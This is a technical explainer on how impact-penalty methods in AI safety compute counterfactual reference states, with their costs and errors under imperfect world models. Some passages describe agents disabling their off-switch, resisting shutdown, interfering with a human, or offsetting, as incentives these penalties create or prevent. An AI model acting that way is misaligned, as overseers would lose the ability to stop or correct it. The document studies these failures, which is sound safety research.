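# Computing counterfactual reference states with imperfect world models

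## Why a reference state has to be computed

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. One family of methods for reducing side effects subtracts an *impact penalty* from the agent's task reward. The size of the penalty depends on how far the world has departed from a *reference state*, which many papers call a baseline. In most published versions, the reference state is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Nobody observes that world, so it has to be computed with a model of how the environment behaves, and any error in the computation affects the penalty.

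In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues describe a household robot that has to move a box across a room containing a vase it might knock over. If the designer rewards the robot only for arriving quickly, and the fastest path runs through the vase, a robot that maximises the reward will break it. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the robot could also scratch furniture or bump into people. Jan Leike and colleagues judged in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that writing out every such constraint by hand is laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale. With a general penalty on impact, the designer would not have to list them all.

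### The penalised reward

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps. It has a set of states $S$, each a full description of the environment at one moment (where the robot is, where the box is, whether the vase is whole), and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores the agent on its task. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state.

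To this Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add one special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as turning the agent off for that time step. Their agent then receives, at every step,

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\cdot d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}),$$

or, without the time indices, $r(s,a) - \beta\cdot d(s;s')$. The first term is the ordinary task reward. In the second, $s$ is the state that the agent's action led to and $s'$ is the reference state for the same moment. The *deviation measure* $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and $\beta$ sets how much task reward one unit of deviation costs.

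The exchange rate $\beta$ is needed because some tasks require damage. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and a hard rule against irreversible change would forbid this however large the reward. A penalty lets the agent break the eggs if the reward is large enough, but still stops it from walking through the vase just to save a moment.

### Three candidates for the reference state

The formula does not specify $s'$, and there are three main choices for it in the literature. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, the number in brackets is the time at which the imagined agent stops acting.

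| Reference state | Symbol | How the designer obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state reference | $s_0$ | Record the state when the agent begins |
| Initial inaction reference | $s_t^{(0)}$ | Predict $t$ steps of inaction from $s_0$ |
| Stepwise inaction reference | $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | Predict one step of inaction from $s_{t-1}$ |

After a robot has worked for ten steps in a room with a clock, the starting-state reference has the robot at the door and the clock ten ticks behind. In the initial inaction reference, the clock shows the current time, but the robot is still at the door and everything it moved is in its original place. The stepwise inaction reference keeps everything the robot did through step nine, then advances only the clock by one tick.

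The starting state needs no computation because the designer stores it once. The two inaction references describe events that did not happen. In the initial version, the robot does nothing from the start, whereas the real robot has been busy since then. In the stepwise version, the robot stands still only at the current step. If the real robot moved at step nine, the state that standing still would have led to never came about. The agent has to predict that state because it cannot observe it, however good the robot's cameras are.

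### Measuring the deviation

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the reference state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with each extra step, and is 0 if no policy ever arrives. When $\gamma_r = 1$ the delay stops mattering, and $R$ is the best achievable probability of getting there at all. The unreachability measure is then $1 - R(s;s')$. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything that rules out a return, so it gives a hundred broken vases the same penalty as one.

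*Relative reachability* repairs this by looking at every state the agent might want to get to:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

For each state $x$, the deviation measure takes how much less reachable $x$ is from the actual state than from the reference state, counts gains as zero, and averages over all states. Take a room with only four states, where the robot is on the left or the right and the vase is whole or broken. If the vase is whole in the reference state, the robot can reach all four states from there, since it could always break the vase. If the vase is broken in the actual state, the robot can reach only the two states with a broken vase. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the deviation is $(1+1+0+0)/4$, or one half.

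*Attainable utility*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states by a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things an agent might one day have to do. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use,

$$d_{AU}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|,$$

where $V_r(s)$ is the largest discounted total of reward $r$ that any policy could collect from state $s$. If one auxiliary function pays 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, and the discount factor is 0.9, then $V_r$ is 10 before the accident and 0 after it. The auxiliary functions need not be well chosen. In a test in which the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated ones sufficed.

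The absolute value makes gains count as impact as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose it with shutdown in mind. An agent that disables its own off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a measure of losses alone would not count this as impact.

### Why anyone accepts the harder computation

A recorded starting state works well as long as only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands, as Turner and colleagues point out. This penalty does little harm if the agent can't affect the clock, but it becomes a problem if the agent can.

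Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right each time the agent acts, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Stepping into the sushi's square takes the dish off the belt, but the agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps without doing so. They scaled performance so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and removing the sushi scored 0.

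An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8, because it left the sushi alone most of the time. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state scored 0, because they took the sushi off the belt. The same penalties scored near optimal with either inaction reference. Using the easy-to-compute starting state as the reference therefore left the human worse off than having no penalty.

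Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. If the reference state is the starting state, which contains the sushi, the agent is penalized for this loss unless it stops the human from eating. In the inaction future the human eats the sushi too, so an agent compared against that future gets no penalty for the loss and has no incentive to interfere.

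Unreachability avoided the problem only because of a quirk of the environment. The agent cannot return to the exact starting configuration whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum throughout and doesn't affect the agent's decisions. Victoria Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld in an interview on the podcast AXRP.

The behaviour in the sushi test goes by the name of *interference*, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave it a formal definition. Take away the task reward, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward meant to prevent side effects, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted total that policy $\pi$ then collects from the start. An interference incentive exists if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ satisfies

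$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0),$$

where $\pi'$ is the *default policy*, the behaviour that counts as doing nothing. In other words, an agent with no job to do would still gain by doing something. Their own auxiliary reward pays the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without an inaction reference it produced one interference per episode in the sushi gridworld; with the initial inaction reference it produced none. They also proved that in deterministic environments the second version leaves no interference incentive.

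Turner and colleagues got the same result with a pallet that moves towards a human. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with a starting-state reference stopped the pallet.

Each of these tiny environments was designed to bring out one behaviour. In the sushi test, the two routes to the goal take equally long, so even a very small penalty can decide between them. The test therefore shows the direction of the incentive but gives little evidence of how often it would outweigh an opposing incentive from the task. The direction is the important part here, and it follows from the definition of the starting-state reference rather than from any detail of the grid.

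### Offsetting, and the choice between the two inaction references

The initial inaction reference has its own fault. It can encourage *offsetting*, in which the agent collects a reward and then undoes what earned it. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase is broken in the inaction future, an intact vase counts as impact at every later step. With five of the eight penalty variants Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise reference, the agent behaved well under all eight variants, because once it has taken the vase off, the vase is safe in the reference state too.

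That result made stepwise inaction look like the best choice in 2018, but two years later Krakovna and colleagues argued for the initial reference. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Closing the door is offsetting in the strict sense, because the agent undoes an effect of its own action, but it is also what the owner wants. Under the stepwise reference, the open door is already part of the default, so the agent has no reason to close it, even when the designer adds inaction rollouts (simulated futures of further inaction) to catch delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues would rather keep the initial reference and fix the vase test through the task, by giving the agent reward for every state in which the vase is whole.

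Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that this fix generalises. A reward high enough to prevent the undoing may also make the agent ignore side effects that follow from the finished task. Many tasks have no distinct finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that the field needs a new reference state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the same three options and still adopts the stepwise version. None of these positions supports going back to the recorded starting state, so the prediction problem remains whichever of them is right.

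### What counts as doing nothing

Krakovna credits the idea of comparing outcomes with inaction to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their utility function, $U = u - \mu R$, has the same form as the penalised reward, with $u$ for the goal, $R$ for the impact and $\mu$ for the exchange rate, but they define inaction differently. They imagine that the signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The reference is the probability distribution over worlds given $\neg X$, meaning the AI never came on, and low impact means that the worlds given $X$ are not too different from those given $\neg X$.

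A no-op policy describes an agent that is present and running but does nothing, which is different from an agent that is off. Lindner and colleagues note that the mere presence of an agent can influence its environment. People may wait for an idle robot to act, or leave work for it. They will respond differently to one that is off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that if the signal failed, the humans would probably just try turning the AI on again.

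The no-op policy is much easier to compute with than the never-switched-on world, because the no-op is one of the agent's actions and the transition function already covers it. The never-switched-on world requires a model of how the environment runs without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines one as a matrix $P_\emptyset$, separate from the transition matrices for the agent's actions, that covers the case in which nobody deploys the agent. It calls an outcome detrimental when its value falls below the expected value of the trajectory that $P_\emptyset$ generates. This is enough to define a threshold in theory, but a working penalty would require someone to specify the entries of $P_\emptyset$.

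### The three inputs

To compute a reference state, a designer has to supply a branch point, a default policy and a world model.

The branch point is the state at which the imagined history leaves the real one. It is $s_0$ for the initial inaction reference and $s_{t-1}$ for the stepwise one. The agent has been in both states, so it can take this input from its records, at least where it can observe the full state.

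The default policy specifies what the imagined agent does from there. In a gridworld, the agent repeats the no-op. But Amodei and colleagues note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is anything but passive. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. A no-op would crash the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the car is wrecked in the reference state anyway. Researchers disagree about what the default policy is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to be safe, while Krakovna and colleagues, in 2020, want it to represent what happens by default, good or bad, because it is meant to filter out whatever the agent did not cause.

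A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state from a state and an action. It can be an exact simulator, which is equivalent to the transition function, or a neural network trained on past experience. Some recent work trains models to answer the counterfactual question directly. *Look Back* (2026) studies models that predict how an agent's observations would have changed under alternative actions, and finds that the model's error bounds the bias in what the agent learns from them. The experiments that supported inaction references had no model error. In their 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues took the outcomes of the no-op from a perfect model of the environment, and the planning agents of Turner and colleagues also had perfect models. The near-optimal scores therefore come from a setting in which the computed reference state is never wrong.

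## The computation step by step, and what it costs

A designer obtains an inaction reference by running a world model forward under the default policy. The published procedures differ in where that run starts and how far it goes, and these two choices determine much of the computation required. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, an early version of their paper, noted that finding the default state requires being able to simulate the environment, though perhaps not a full causal model of it. If the default is the no-op, the model only has to predict what the no-op leads to in each state. It doesn't have to cover the agent's other actions, because the agent observes their results directly.

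### A simulated copy beside the real world

For the initial inaction reference, the designer keeps a second, simulated world and advances it in step with the real one. Krakovna and colleagues set this out as an algorithm in 2020. Their version pays an auxiliary reward where others subtract a penalty, but the simulation is the same:

1. Copy the starting state, so that $s'_0 = s_0$.
2. Let the agent take its action $a_t$ in the real world, and observe $s_{t+1}$.
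3. Let the default policy choose an action $a'_t$ in the simulated state $s'_t$, and use the world model to predict $s'_{t+1}$.
4. Compute $d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$, multiply it by $\beta$ and subtract the result from the task reward.
5. Keep $s'_{t+1}$ and go back to step 2.

The computation takes one prediction per real step. The simulated world is never corrected against the real one, so the reference state at step 1,000 comes from 1,000 predictions in a row, each of which can add error.

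The simulated run never includes the agent's actions. If the environment is deterministic and every episode begins in the same state, the designer can therefore compute the default trajectory once and store it. In the gridworld with a vase on a conveyor belt, an episode lasts 20 steps and training lasts 10,000 episodes, so 20 predictions are enough for all 200,000 steps.

That saving disappears when the starting state changes from one episode to the next, as it does in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). This benchmark is built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. To find the reference state at time $t$, Wainwright and Eckersley advance a copy of the starting state by $t$ steps. Many of their levels are chaotic or contain chance events, so they compare 1,000 successive states from the inaction run with 1,000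 from the agent's run. This adds about $t + 2{,}000$ simulated steps to an episode of length $t$. They say this takes a lot of computation and think it makes most sense at the end of an episode.

### A new branch at every step

For the stepwise inaction reference, the designer starts a fresh simulation each time the agent acts. With inaction rollouts added, the procedure is:

1. Store the real state $s_{t-1}$ before the agent acts.
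2. Let the agent act, and observe $s_t$.
3. Go back to the stored state and use the model to predict the outcome of a no-op. This is the reference state $s'_t$.
4. From the real state $s_t$, simulate $H$ steps of the default policy.
5. From the reference state $s'_t$, simulate $H$ steps of the default policy.
6. Compare the two simulated futures, and subtract $\beta$ times the difference from the task reward.
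7. Discard the simulated states and go back to step 1, with $s_t$ as the new stored state.

Each branch starts from a state the agent has actually visited, so no simulated history runs longer than $H+1$ steps. But the designer needs a model that can start from any state the agent reaches, whereas the parallel copy only has to continue from its own last state.

Without the rollouts in steps 4 and 5, the procedure misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and five steps later the vase will fall off the end and break. Just after the agent's move, the vase is whole in both the real state and the reference state, where it is still on the table. One step later, the new reference branches from a state in which the vase is already on the belt, so the vase moves along the belt there too. The vase then breaks in both the real state and the reference state, so the agent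 is never penalized for breaking it.

Reachability and attainable utility miss this, even though they also depend on future outcomes, because they are calculated under the best policy for each target state or auxiliary reward. The best policy for keeping the vase whole is to lift it off the belt again, so they measure what the agent could still save. A rollout instead measures what will happen if the agent does nothing more.

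Turner and colleagues calculate this gap for an off-switch. Their agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives it 1 for every step it is running. Disabling the switch at the first step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the best policy for this reward would disable the switch at the second step. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. If the baseline were instead a future in which the agent shuts down, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

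In their tests, the agent without rollouts disabled the switch unless they set the penalty so high that it never went to the goal. The agent with rollouts left the switch alone.

### Averaging over the rollout

The two groups compare the simulated futures differently. Turner and colleagues compare the auxiliary values at a single moment, the end of the rollout. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over the whole of it. Let $V(s)$ be the value of state $s$ for one target state or one auxiliary reward, and let $s^{(k)}$ be the state that $k$ steps of inaction lead to from $s$. The rollout value is

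$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V\big(s^{(k)}\big),$$

and the deviation measure then uses $RV$ wherever it used $V$. In a deterministic environment, one step of inaction from $s$ leads to a single state, $I(s)$, and the sum collapses into a recursion:

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V(s) + \gamma\, RV(I(s)).$$

(The paper prints this with the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of both terms, which conflicts with its own definition. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that stays whole forever would then score about 0.01 instead of 1.)

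In the example of the vase on the belt, with $\gamma = 0.99$, let $V$ be 1 while the agent could still save the vase and 0 once it has broken. The broken state has $RV = 0$. One step earlier, $RV = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01$. Two steps earlier it is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0199$, and five steps earlier, when the agent has just put the vase down, it is 0.049. In the reference state the vase stays on the table permanently, so $RV = 1$. The difference is 0.951, so the agent receives a penalty of almost the full value of the vase when it puts the vase on the belt, and no further penalty if it leaves the vase there.

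In an environment where nothing changes by itself, $I(s) = s$, so $RV(s) = V(s)$ and the rollouts add nothing. In a small deterministic environment, the rollouts take very little compute because of the recursion. The designer needs one no-op prediction for each distinct state and can then solve for every $RV$ exactly, without cutting the rollouts off.

If the environment has chance events, a no-op can lead to several different states, so the designer has to average over them or draw samples. Krakovna and colleagues could not report stepwise results for an off-switch gridworld borrowed from Turner and colleagues, because it violated the assumption of determinism that their recursive rollouts relied on.

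### The open door

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect, but once the agent has been penalized, they give it no reason to prevent the effect. They therefore do not help in Krakovna and colleagues' shopping example.

When the agent opens the front door, the vase breaks in the rollout from the real state and survives in the rollout from the reference state. The agent receives the penalty for the vase at this point, whether or not it later closes the door, because the penalty depends only on the simulated futures. The next reference state branches from one where the door is already open, so the vase breaks in both rollouts.

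| What the agent does | Stepwise reference with rollouts | Initial inaction reference |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | Pays for the predicted breakage | Pays nothing for the vase yet |
| Walks away, and the vase breaks | Pays nothing more | Pays at every step from then on |
| Closes the door | Gets nothing back | Pays nothing for the vase |

If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, as attainable utility does, the agent would receive a second penalty for closing the door. Closing it replaces a future in which the vase breaks with one in which it stays whole, so the two rollouts differ again.

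The failure arises only when the task requires the action that sets off the delayed effect. If the agent could leave through a door that the wind does not reach, the penalty for opening the first door would steer it there, which is the purpose of the rollouts. But many tasks involve a step that is harmless only if the agent tidies up afterward, and for those the parallel copy gives the better incentive. It also takes much less computation than the rollouts.

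### Which policy the rollout follows

Lindner and colleagues accept inaction as the logical choice for the rollout from the reference state, but they object to using it for the rollout from the real state, where it means that the agent takes one action and can then never act again. In the simulation, an agent that jumps cannot prepare its landing, so it is penalized for a fall that it would avoid in reality. The same applies to any action that is safe only as the start of a sequence, such as pulling out into traffic. They suggest rolling out the agent's current policy from the real state instead.

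The definition allows this, since the post *(In)action rollouts* defines the rollout for any fixed policy and says that the no-op policy is not necessary. Doing this would also help with the door. An agent whose policy is to close the door behind it would receive no penalty for the vase when it opens the door, while an agent that leaves the door open would receive the full penalty.

The change makes the computation harder, however. An inaction rollout needs only the outcomes of no-ops, whereas a rollout of the agent's policy needs a model of every action the agent might take. The penalty also now depends on the policy, which itself depends on the penalty, so each update during training makes the stored rollout values out of date. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward is a fixed function of the state and action.

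Keeping inaction on both branches brings back the problem of the car on the winding road, and a longer rollout makes it worse. The car may come to no harm after one step without steering, but after fifty it has probably crashed on both branches. Lindner and colleagues point out that the initial inaction reference is not always safe either, since an agent may take over a car that is already moving.

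### Counting model calls

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of steps the real agent takes ($T$), the number of steps in each rollout ($H$), and the number of times the designer repeats each simulation to sample chance events ($N$). Each model call predicts one next state. The starting-state reference needs no model calls, and Wainwright and Eckersley note that this is its attraction. The parallel copy needs one call per real step and sample. The branching procedure needs one call for the reference state and $H$ calls for each of the two rollouts.

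| Reference state | Model calls | With $T=1000$, $H=50$, $N=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 |
| Initial inaction | $N\cdot T$ | 20,000 |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | $N\cdot T$ | 20,000 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | $N\cdot T\cdot(1+2H)$ | 2,020,000 |

The rollouts multiply the number of simulated steps by 101. SafeLife runs at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core. At 2,000 steps per second, the agent's own 1,000 steps take half a second, and the 2.02 million simulated ones take about 17 minutes. Wainwright and Eckersley found that an agent can learn the basic tasks within a million steps. Over that much training, a stepwise penalty with these settings would add nearly 12 days of simulation on one core, while the parallel copy would add just under three hours. SafeLife is a simple grid simulator, and these times would rise in proportion with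 a slower model, such as a large generative one.

In a deterministic environment, the designer can avoid most of this computation. One sample is enough, so $N = 1$, which cuts the total to 101,000 calls. The rollouts also overlap. At time $t$, the designer simulates inaction from the real state $s_t$. The first state of that rollout, $I(s_t)$, is the reference state for time $t+1$, and the rest is the rollout from that reference state, missing only its last step. So after the first step, each real step needs only $H$ new calls for the rollout from the new real state and one to extend the old rollout. The total is then $T(1+H)+H$, or 51,050. This reuse requires both branches to follow inaction. If the designer switches the real branch to the agent's current policy, as Lindner and colleagues propose, the old rollout no longer passes through the next reference state.

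Planning, by contrast, takes more model calls, because a planner has to compute the penalty for every action before choosing one. The counts above assume that the agent has already acted and needs only the penalty for that action. With $|A|$ actions, including the no-op, planning takes $|A|(1+H)$ calls per state and sample, because the no-op's rollout can serve as the reference for all the other actions. With five actions and 50 rollout steps, that is 255 calls instead of 101.

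Looking further ahead takes far more computation. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues had five actions and planned nine steps ahead, which gives $5^9$, or about 1.95 million, possible action sequences. In a small gridworld, most of these lead to the same few states, so a planner can store its results and reuse them. In a larger environment, states would seldom repeat, so it could seldom do this.

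Parallel hardware can run the samples and the two branches at the same time, but the steps within a rollout must run in order. A robot that decides ten times a second and uses 50-step rollouts therefore has less than two milliseconds for each prediction, however many processors it has. An agent trained by trial and error does not face this limit, because it needs the penalty only during training and makes no model calls once its policy is fixed.

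### What a short rollout misses

The obvious way to save money is to make $H$ smaller. In the discounted average, the share of the weight that lies beyond $H$ steps is about $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 50$ this is $0.99^{50}$, or 0.605, so a 50-step rollout leaves out about 60 per cent of the weight. To leave out only 1 per cent, the designer needs

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99} \approx 460$$

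steps, and the example above then takes 18.4 million model calls. At Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, it would take about 1,150 steps to leave out the same 1 per cent.

How much this matters depends on when the effects occur. If a vase breaks immediately, both rollouts stop changing right away, and the designer can recover the missing weight by rescaling the sum. Rescaling doesn't help with late effects. Suppose the agent puts the vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off the end and break after 60 steps. Both 50-step rollouts finish with the vase whole, so the agent isn't penalized for putting it there. It isn't penalized later either, because from the next step onward the vase is on the belt in the reference state too. With a stepwise reference, an effect that lies beyond the horizon when the agent acts can therefore escape the penalty permanently. With the parallel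 copy, the difference would appear as soon as the vase broke.

Turner and colleagues found that their results were not sensitive to the rollout length $H$, as long as the rollout was long enough to include the relevant interaction. This was easy to arrange in their gridworlds, where the off-switch took effect within two steps and episodes lasted at most 20. A designer who does not know in advance which side effects to expect cannot choose $H$ this way.

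The designer can also draw the rollout length at random. If length $k$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ and the designer records only the value of the final state, the expected result is exactly $RV$, with no truncation error. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the mean length is 99 steps, well below 460. Single draws vary a great deal, however, so the designer needs more of them, which offsets some of the reduction in computation.

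### The cost of the deviation measure

Once the designer has both states, they still have to compare them, and computing the exact deviation measure can require more computation than the simulation. Relative reachability depends on how easily the agent can get from the current state to every other state, so it needs a value for every pair of states. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states, which itself grows very quickly with the number of objects.

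On a board with 30 open squares, an agent and one box can be in 870 states, which gives about 757,000 pairs of states. With two identical boxes there are 12,180 states and 148 million pairs. With three there are 109,620 states and 12 billion pairs, and a table with four bytes per entry takes up 48 gigabytes. Rollouts add look-ups, because the designer wants the deviation at every simulated state. On the three-box board with $H = 50$, that is about 11 million look-ups for each real step.

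In the first version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues computed the penalty with full knowledge of the environment. In a later version, the agent built a table of reachability between states from its own experience. It began by assuming that no state could reach any other. After each move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it updated the entry for every pair $x, y$ where it could get from $x$ to $s_t$ and from $s_{t+1}$ to $y$. In a well-connected grid, these pairs can make up most of the table. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a representative subset of states.

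Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method, which rewards the agent for keeping future tasks achievable, has the same difficulty because each possible goal state is a separate task. They tested it on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The exact method caused no side effects with two boxes, but ran out of memory with three.

They replaced the table with a small neural network that estimates the value from a state and a goal. This version took 0.2 seconds per episode but was less reliable. On the two-box level, the agent now caused about 0.5 side effects per episode. On the three-box level it caused about 1, compared with 3 for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

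Attainable utility needs one value function for each auxiliary reward instead of the all-pairs table. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, which for the three-box board with five actions makes about 16 million entries instead of 12 billion. These entries still cover every state, which is impossible for a SafeLife board. Even if each cell is only alive or dead, a 26 by 26 grid has $2^{676}$ states, a 204-digit number. At that size the designer has to estimate the values with a learned function, whichever deviation measure is used.

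### The perfect model in the early experiments

These counts assume the agent already has a world model. The agents in the 2018 experiments had a perfect one, so they never had to learn what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues left methods that don't need a model to future work.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues replaced the exact model with samples from the agent's own experience of what the no-op had led to in each state. Where the agent had never tried the no-op, it assumed that the state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model, but the agents trained for at least 50,000 episodes on small grids, which gave them many chances to try the no-op in the states that mattered.

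## How a wrong reference state becomes spurious or missed impact

Outside a small gridworld, a world model will get some of its predictions wrong. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that no agent has access to the real world's true transition function, so it has to compute both the reference state and the deviation from it with an imperfect model. They leave open how a misspecified impact measure compares with the true one. Part of the answer follows from the definitions if the deviation measure is correct and only the reference state is wrong.

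Let $s$ be the real state, which the agent observes, $s'$ the true reference state, and $\hat{s}'$ the model's prediction of $s'$. The agent should be penalized for $d(s;s')$ but is penalized for $d(s;\hat{s}')$ instead. Any excess penalty caused by this error is *spurious impact*, and any shortfall is *missed impact*.

### Two bounds on the error

Krakovna and colleagues do not give error bounds for relative reachability, but two follow from their definition. The derivation needs one fact about numbers. For any $a$, $b$ and $c$,

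$$\max(a-c,0)\le\max(a-b,0)+\max(b-c,0).$$

Now let $a=R(\hat{s}';x)$, $b=R(s';x)$ and $c=R(s;x)$, and average over all states $x$. This gives

$$d(s;\hat{s}')\le d(s;s')+d(s';\hat{s}').$$

Swapping $s'$ and $\hat{s}'$ gives

$$d(s;s')\le d(s;\hat{s}')+d(\hat{s}';s').$$

The term $d(s';\hat{s}')$ measures what the agent could reach from the predicted reference but not from the true one. It is positive when the model predicts a world more intact than inaction would have produced, and it limits how much spurious impact the error can add. The reverse term, $d(\hat{s}';s')$, is positive when the model predicts a world that is too damaged, and it limits how much real impact the error can hide.

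Relative reachability keeps these two cases apart because it ignores gains. Attainable utility counts gains and losses alike, so its two bounds merge into one:

$$|d(s;\hat{s}')-d(s;s')|\le d(s';\hat{s}').$$

An error in either direction can cause spurious or missed impact. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a vase would have fallen off its shelf. Attainable utility penalizes the agent for the vase still being whole, even if the agent never touched it, whereas relative reachability gives no penalty.

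The unreachability measure is much more sensitive to prediction errors. If the prediction contains even one detail the agent cannot bring about, the agent can never reach the predicted state, and the measure stays at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent does.

### A room with ten objects

In a hypothetical room with ten objects, a person clears two away while the agent works, and the agent breaks a vase. The agent can remove or break any remaining object, but it cannot mend a broken one or bring back a cleared one. The true reference state contains eight intact objects, and the real room contains seven.

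The simplest deviation measure is the share of the ten objects that are in the reference state but missing from the real room. Relative reachability instead counts arrangements of the room. With $n$ objects left, each can stay or go, so the agent can reach $2^n$ of the 1,024 possible arrangements (ignoring the agent's position and setting $\gamma_r=1$).

| The model's prediction | Objects in the reference | Share lost | Relative reachability |
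|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Leaves out the person | 10 | 0.3 | 0.875 |
| The vase falls without the agent | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not represent the vase at all | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out one of the cleared objects, and the vase falls | 8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

Leaving out the person triples the penalty under the simple measure and multiplies it by seven under relative reachability, where each extra object in the reference doubles the number of arrangements. How much a prediction error distorts the penalty therefore depends on the deviation measure as well as on the error.

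A model that wrongly predicts the vase's fall and a model that cannot represent the vase both give a penalty of zero, but they need different repairs. Better prediction would fix the first case but not the second, because the vase is also missing from the agent's description of the real room. The two bounds do not cover the second case, because they assume that all three states come from a complete description.

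A model that lacks a feature can sometimes still capture changes to it through their effects on other features. Naiff and Goel note that people would call the moon's disappearance a high impact even if they did not care about the moon itself, because of everything that would follow. Similarly, a model that does not represent vases might still represent the shards on the floor when one breaks.

Leaving features out of a model also has an advantage, since the model cannot mispredict what it does not represent. Lindner and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's warning against overly fine-grained features. In their example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop should use broad aggregates instead of modeling each potential customer. Coarsening the model in this way reduces spurious impact but risks more missed impact.

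The error in the last row of the table is the hardest to notice. The agent breaks the vase and receives a penalty of the right size, 0.1, but the penalty is for something the person cleared away. The agent would have received the same penalty if it had spared the vase, so it has no reason to be careful with the vase. A designer who checked only the size of the penalty would find nothing wrong.

A model that leaves out a person can cause missed impact as well as spurious impact. Suppose the person was coming to repair a chair and the agent locked the door. The chair is repaired in the true reference state but still broken in the real room. A model without the person predicts a broken chair, which matches the real room, so the agent receives no penalty for locking the door.

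### Errors the agent cannot change

A wrong penalty matters only if it changes what the agent does. Suppose the error adds the same amount $c$ at every step, whatever the agent does. Over $T$ steps without discounting, every policy loses $\beta cT$, so the best policy doesn't change. This is why the unreachability penalty did no harm in the sushi test, where it stayed at its maximum throughout.

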